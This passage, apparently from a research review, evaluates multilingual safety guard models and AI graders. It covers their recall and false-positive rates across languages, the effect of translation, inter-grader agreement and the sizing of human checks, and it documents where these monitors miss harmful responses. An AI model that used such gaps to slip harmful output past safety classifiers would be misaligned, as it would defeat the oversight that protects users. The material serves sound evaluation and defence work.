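| Llama Guard 4 12B | No | 3 | 13 |
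| Llama Guard 3 8B | No | 5 | 0 |
| Nemotron v3 8B | No | 9 | 0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | No | 24 | 17 |
| BabelGuard 7B | No | 38 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Yes | 44 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | No | 45 | 45 |
| BabelGuard 7B | Yes | 49 | 0 |

Llama Guard 3 1B has one of the highest recalls only because it flags 45% of all responses. PolyGuard-Qwen's recall of 24% also overstates how well it distinguishes harmful responses from safe ones, since it flags 17% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 4 flags safe responses more often than harmful ones. One possible reason is that BabelSafe's safe responses discuss a banned practice to discourage it, while many of the harmful ones describe it in calm, bureaucratic language.

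English does not seem to be easier than other languages. Zhao and colleagues give scores by language only for BabelGuard 7B, whose F1 on responses is 0.66 in English and ranges from 0.62 (German) to 0.68 (French and Spanish) in the other languages. Because its false positive rate is almost zero, these scores correspond to a recall of about 49% in English and 45% to 52% in the other languages. The Dutch, German, Italian and Spanish rules all come from the EU AI Act, yet the F1 scores for these four languages span the whole range, so differences between national laws are not needed to explain the variation.

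This evenness may not extend to other guards, because BabelGuard was trained in every language, on prompts written to break the same rules in all 13 settings. Llama Guard 3 might do better in English than in Turkish, but the published figures do not show whether it does.

Many of the rules don't appear in guards' own category lists. Of the 23 Japanese rules, five concern a duty to cooperate with government policy and three forbid obstructing the promotion of research and development. Some German rules require conformity assessment and CE marking, the label that shows a product meets EU requirements. Some of the 17 sources are draft laws or voluntary guidelines, so breaking a rule is not always illegal.

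Supplying the rule raises BabelGuard 7B's recall on responses from 38% to 49%. Zhao and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the guard on rules they had kept out of its training. Supplying the unfamiliar rule raised its recall on responses from 27% to 42%. Its FPR stayed at 1% or less, so the extra catches did not come from a general increase in flagging.

BabelGuard still misses more than half of the harmful responses, and confusion between rules doesn't seem to be the cause. In a smaller test, it received 100 harmful responses, each with three to six candidate rules. It flagged 43% of the responses and also named the right rule for 43%, so it identifies the right rule when it detects a violation but often fails to detect one.

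The guard may miss harmful responses partly because it lacks context. When given the rule, it catches 97% of the harmful prompts that produced the responses, but it probably saw each response without its prompt, which would have made the response's purpose clear.

Doubtful labels may explain some of the remaining misses, since the native speakers' majority verdict did not match about one in six of the response labels. The published scores imply that a little under half of all the responses are labelled harmful. If every disputed label were one of these, the native speakers would have rejected or split over nearly four in ten of the harmful labels, and a guard that agreed with them would have a recall of only about 60%. Compared with that figure, a recall of 44% or 49% would look much better, but disputed labels could not account for a recall of 5%.

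### Missing knowledge or missing rules

Guards may miss these responses because their training data contains too little about local customs and laws, in which case the remedy is more local data. They may also miss them because the tests apply rules that the guards were never given, which calls for a better written policy.

Supplying unfamiliar rules improved performance on BabelSafe, which shows that missing rules explain much of its result for guards with fixed category lists. Missing rules probably matter in SEA-SafeguardBench too. Its annotators used Llama Guard 3's 14 categories plus a rule that text must be culturally appropriate for people in the country "in terms of tradition and regulation". The guards did not receive this rule, and neither did the general-purpose models in the main comparison.

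Llama Guard 3 gives the cultural responses low scores, but those scores still partly rank harmful responses above harmless ones. This also fits the explanation that the guard detects something objectionable that its policy does not forbid. It is not proof, because a guard that has learned a norm only vaguely might also give low scores.

Other cases do require local knowledge. In an example from Tasawong and colleagues, a user writes as if everyone in Indonesia is Muslim, and the AI system's reply praises the country's "harmony and unity in faith". The wording isn't hostile, so a guard model can label the reply harmful only if it has information about Indonesia's large religious minorities and if its policy treats ignoring their existence as a harm.

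An experiment with existing material could show how much each explanation contributes. The cultural part of SEA-SafeguardBench draws on lists of about 120 things not to do in each country. A developer could give the relevant list to a guard that accepts written policies, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, and compare its recall and FPR on the clearly harmful and safe responses with and without the list. If recall rose close to its level on general responses while the FPR stayed low, missing rules would be the main problem, and a developer could fix much of it by writing the norms down. If recall barely rose, the guard would need training on local examples.

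## Languages with no labelled responses: translation and small human checks

Researchers now use guard models to grade AI systems' responses in dozens of languages for which nobody has published labelled responses, so the guards' recall and false-positive rates in those languages are unknown. Two fairly cheap remedies are to translate each response into English before judging it and to have people check a small sample of the guards' labels.

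### One grader for 44 languages

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open AI systems on harmful prompts in 44 languages and on a separate set in 60. They replaced the harmful phrases in English prompts with placeholders, had a language model translate the rest, and then filled in the placeholders in the target language. They used gpt-oss-safeguard 120B to grade the responses. Each system answered 362,100 prompts in the 44-language set alone, far more than people could label.

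The labelled response sets described in earlier sections cover 24 of those 44 languages. The other 20 include Albanian, Amharic, Greek, Persian, Swiss German and Ukrainian. There is little evidence about this grader even in the 24 covered languages. In UbuntuGuard, the grader was clearly less accurate in African languages than in English.

On the 60-language track, the grader flagged at most 1.2% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers to translated prompts in any language. That figure includes any false alarms, so the false-positive rate on Qwen's answers can't be much higher unless most of them were harmful. However, Qwen's safe answers are probably mostly refusals, and a hesitant answer that discusses the topic may be harder to judge.

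The grader's recall is harder to estimate. It still flags answers in lower-resource languages, unlike ShieldGemma 2B, which stops flagging in Burmese. For another system, Olmo 3.1 32B, it flagged 16.8% of answers in Yoruba and 15.2% in Zulu, but it could have missed many other harmful ones.

In one of the study's more surprising results, the grader flagged 8.0% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers in English on the 60-language track and an average of 5.3% in the other languages. If Llama were equally unsafe in every language and the grader's recall was 90% in English, its recall elsewhere would have to be about 60% to produce that drop. Poor recall in lower-resource languages is an unlikely explanation, because the lowest rates were in languages that graders usually handle well, such as Dutch (0.4%) and Spanish (0.5%), while the highest were in Yoruba (16.0%) and Nepali (15.7%).

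### Checking one grader with another

In the study's human evaluation, fluent speakers with safety experience rated only prompts, making 600 judgements in 11 languages. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels and 65% of the "benign" ones, but these figures don't measure how well the grader labels responses.

Neuwinger and colleagues used other models to check the grader itself. They drew 5,000 graded responses from six versions of two small AI systems, then had Llama Guard 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model, re-judge the answers to harmful prompts.

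They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. Like Krippendorff's alpha, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of responses on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each labels a response harmful. The table gives the kappa between each second judge and gpt-oss-safeguard, with languages grouped by how much text is available in them.

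| Second judge | English | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Agreement is only moderate in English and lower in every other language. In most disagreements, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a response that Llama 3.3 70B passed. Llama flagged 523 of the 1,134 responses that gpt-oss-safeguard flagged in this sample, and only 29 that it passed. Neuwinger and colleagues explain that gpt-oss-safeguard, their grader, is stricter and counts partial compliance and dual-use information as harmful.

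That explains the overall disagreement better than it explains the fall in agreement from English to low-resource languages. Llama Guard 4, the second judge, misses more harmful responses in many other languages than in English, so kappa may fall because Llama Guard 4 gets worse, because gpt-oss-safeguard gets worse, or because both do. Agreement between the two judges can't show which one is right, and they would agree if both missed harm in Amharic.

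The check is more useful for showing how much the study's conclusions depend on the choice of grader. For Llama 3.1 8B on the 60-language track, the share of harmful answers was higher for translated prompts than for English ones by 5.7 points with gpt-oss-safeguard as the grader, 8.8 with Llama Guard 4 and 10.5 with Llama 3.3 70B. For Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model, the gaps with the same graders were 4.1, −1.6 and 3.5 points respectively. The direction of the gap is mostly the same across graders, but its size can nearly double.

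### Removing garbled responses

An AI system that handles a language badly may repeat one phrase until it runs out of space, and a grader's label for such text means little. On the 44-language track, Neuwinger and colleagues removed four kinds of failed output before grading:

- repetition loops
- answers that merely echo the prompt
- empty replies
- reasoning that used up the length limit without reaching an answer

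The share of usable responses was 99.9% for Gemma 4 31B but only 85.3% for Apertus 70B, which fell into loops on most Amharic prompts.

With the filter, the harmful rate covers only the answers left after loops are removed. Suppose 60 of every 100 Amharic answers are loops and 9% of the remaining 40 are harmful. The reported rate is 9%, but only 3.6 of every 100 prompts produced a harmful answer, which is closer to what a user would encounter. The 60-language results predate the filter and count every response, so the two tracks aren't directly comparable for systems that often loop.

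The filter removes only obvious failures, so barely readable answers like those described in *AfriGuard* would still reach the grader.

### Translating the response into English first

Translation lets a guard work in the language it usually handles best, and the developer needs no labels in the original language. The drawback is that the guard classifies only a translation of the AI system's response, not the original text.

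Mistranslation can remove all the harm from a prompt. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had native speakers rate the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations of MultiJail's English prompts. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and another turned "roofie a drink" into "steal a drink". Of 945 translated prompts, 40 were poor or unintelligible and another 66 had notable problems, although MultiJail's creators had presented them as native translations. Responses are generally harder to translate than prompts.

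Even an accurate translation can lose an insult. One of the German prompts in MSafeTemp, the dataset built by Neuwinger and colleagues, uses "Passdeutsche", a far-right term of abuse for naturalised citizens. The literal English translation, "passport Germans", sounds odd but not insulting. A Ukrainian prompt uses a derogatory word for Russians that a translator might render as just "Russians". Native speakers working with Zhang and colleagues examined 30 perfectly translated prompts that had produced unusual results and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. In five of those, the framing had changed so that, for example, the request sounded less threatening.

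The translator may also refuse, which is partly why Neuwinger and colleagues used placeholders. If it returns "I can't help with that" and the grading pipeline passes that sentence to the guard, the guard will label the refusal safe, even though the original response was harmful. A developer who uses a language model as the translator should therefore check for refusals before grading.

Translation could also cause false alarms. If a translator turns garbled text into fluent English, an unusable answer could become clear instructions, and the guard would label them harmful even though the user never received them.

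Direct comparisons of the two methods on the same responses are hard to find. But SEA-SafeguardBench has the same responses in English and in Southeast Asian languages, so the English results show roughly what a guard would achieve with a perfect translation. Suppose that translation removes the harm from a share d of the harmful responses, and that the guard flags those only as often as it flags safe English ones. Then

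recall after translation = (1 − d) × English recall + d × English FPR

Llama Guard 3 8B has 73% recall and a 7.4% false positive rate in English, but only 44% recall in Burmese. At these rates, translating Burmese responses into English before judging them works better than judging them directly, unless translation ruins more than 44% of the harmful ones. In Thai, where the guard's derived recall is 63%, this break-even point is 15%. For gpt-oss-20b, a general-purpose model that performs well in Burmese, the break-even point in Burmese is 8%.

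Translation is therefore most likely to help when a guard handles the language poorly and a decent translation system exists for that language. A strong multilingual guard has little to gain from translation and could easily lose accuracy.

Researchers could test this without collecting new labels by translating the benchmark's Burmese responses back into English with several systems, then running the same guard on the Burmese text, the back-translation and the English original. This would probably make translation look better than it is, because text that began in English tends to be easy to translate back. A fairer test would use responses that an AI system wrote directly in Burmese.

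### Thirty responses per language

Zhang and colleagues provide a rare table showing GPT-5.2's agreement with people in each language. They collected 1.9 million answers to MultiJail's prompts from commercial AI systems, and GPT-5.2 scored them from 5 (a safe refusal) to 1 (step-by-step help with harm), with 0 for invalid answers. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as safe. GPT-5.2 is a general-purpose language model, so the results don't show how accurate any guard model is.

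Two of the paper's authors also evaluated 300 of the responses, 30 in each of ten languages. They had help from native speakers for Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and used Google Translate for the rest. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each evaluator and GPT-5.2.

| Language | How people read the responses | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Directly | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
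| Chinese | Native speaker | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Thai | Native speaker | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Bengali | Native speaker | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Arabic | Google Translate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Korean | Google Translate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swahili | Google Translate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vietnamese | Google Translate | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Italian | Google Translate | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
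| Javanese | Google Translate | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

Mean kappa averages 0.91 in the six languages read with Google Translate and 0.75 in the three read by native speakers. The scores follow this difference more closely than the amount of text available in each language, which doesn't explain why Chinese scores the same as Bengali or why Swahili has a perfect score.

That difference may be due to chance, or it may arise because a native speaker can notice a threat or a useful detail that both GPT-5.2 and the translation miss. For Swahili, the table compares GPT-5.2's verdicts on the original text with people's verdicts on an English translation. Perfect agreement is good evidence that the translation kept the obvious harms, but it can't reveal any that were lost.

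The differences in kappa also come from very few responses. With 30 responses, of which eight or nine are harmful, a single disagreement gives the 0.92 in the English row. Three disagreements for one evaluator and one for the other would give roughly the Bengali values. The gap between 0.96 and 0.73 therefore comes from roughly three extra disagreements in about 60 judgements.

If a grader and a person agree on 27 responses out of 30, the 95% interval for their true agreement rate runs from about 74% to 97%. If they agree on all 30, it still runs from about 89% to 100%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 30 responses in each language are three systems' answers to only ten prompts.

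Recall is even less certain, because most of the 30 responses are safe. If six of them were harmful and the grader caught all six, its recall could still be as low as about 61%, which means it could miss more than a third of harmful Swahili responses.

The published figures for the second evaluator's overall kappa are also inconsistent. One table gives 0.83 and another gives 0.93, although both describe 300 responses in ten languages. That is a large difference for a check meant to show how far the grader can be trusted.

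High agreement between graders doesn't guarantee stable safety scores either. Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet regrade 9,450 of the responses GPT-5.2 had graded, and the two models' safe-or-unsafe verdicts matched on 94% of them. But few answers were unsafe, so the remaining disagreements were enough to raise the share of GPT-4o mini's answers labelled unsafe by almost half, from 6.6% to 9.7%.

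### Aiming the check at one claim

Small human checks are more informative when they test a specific result. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 labelled 22.0% of answers from xAI's Grok models as unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Either the models were safer in Bengali, or GPT-5.2 missed many harmful Bengali answers.

The researchers examined 300 prompt-response pairs from the systems that seemed least safe in English. The English answers complied in detail, while those in lower-resource languages were short refusals. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 mini look for answers that showed Grok hadn't understood the prompt. It found these in only 2.2% of cases, and correcting for them changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. These checks don't measure GPT-5.2's recall in Bengali, but they make it unlikely that a large number of missed harmful answers explains the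 result.

### Sampling enough to estimate recall

A more informative check would draw separate samples of the responses the grader flagged and those it passed. This takes far less reading than a random sample and still finds harmful responses the grader missed. Neuwinger and colleagues used a version of this design for their second judges, taking extra flagged responses and weighting the results to represent the full set. The same design would work with human reviewers.

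The true harmful rate is then

true rate = flagged share × share of flags that people confirm + passed share × share of passed responses that people find harmful

Suppose a grader flags 10% of the responses in Greek. Fluent readers confirm 80 of 100 flagged responses as harmful and find 6 harmful ones among 300 that the grader passed. The estimated true rate of harmful responses is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 9.8%, and the grader's recall is 0.08 / 0.098, or about 82%.

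Most of the uncertainty comes from those six misses. The 95% interval for the share of passed responses that are harmful is about 0.9% to 4.3%, which puts recall between 67% and 91%. If the readers had looked at only 30 passed responses and found nothing harmful, recall could still be as low as 44%.

So 400 responses would give a rough estimate of recall in one language. Covering the 20 languages without labelled responses would take 8,000 readings, or 16,000 with two readers per response. That is a lot of work, but the number is small compared with the 362,100 prompts each AI system answered. Readers should not see the grader's verdict, which might sway them, and a third person should settle disagreements.

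Some of the people needed are already doing similar work. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes an evaluation in which native speakers from Respond Crisis Translation, a language-support organisation, scored AI responses in Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. The 120 pairs of scenarios concerned refugees and asylum seekers. The scores are public, but they cover six rights-based criteria, so someone would have to label the responses safe or harmful before using them to measure a guard's recall.

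That project also found errors that both translation and a fluent reader may miss. An answer may sound sensible in any language but send an asylum seeker to an aid organisation that doesn't exist, or rely on a law no longer in force. Pakzad reports that guards often approved such answers because they had no way to verify them. If a benchmark counts bad referrals as harmful, its human readers need to be fluent in the language and have time to look up the facts.
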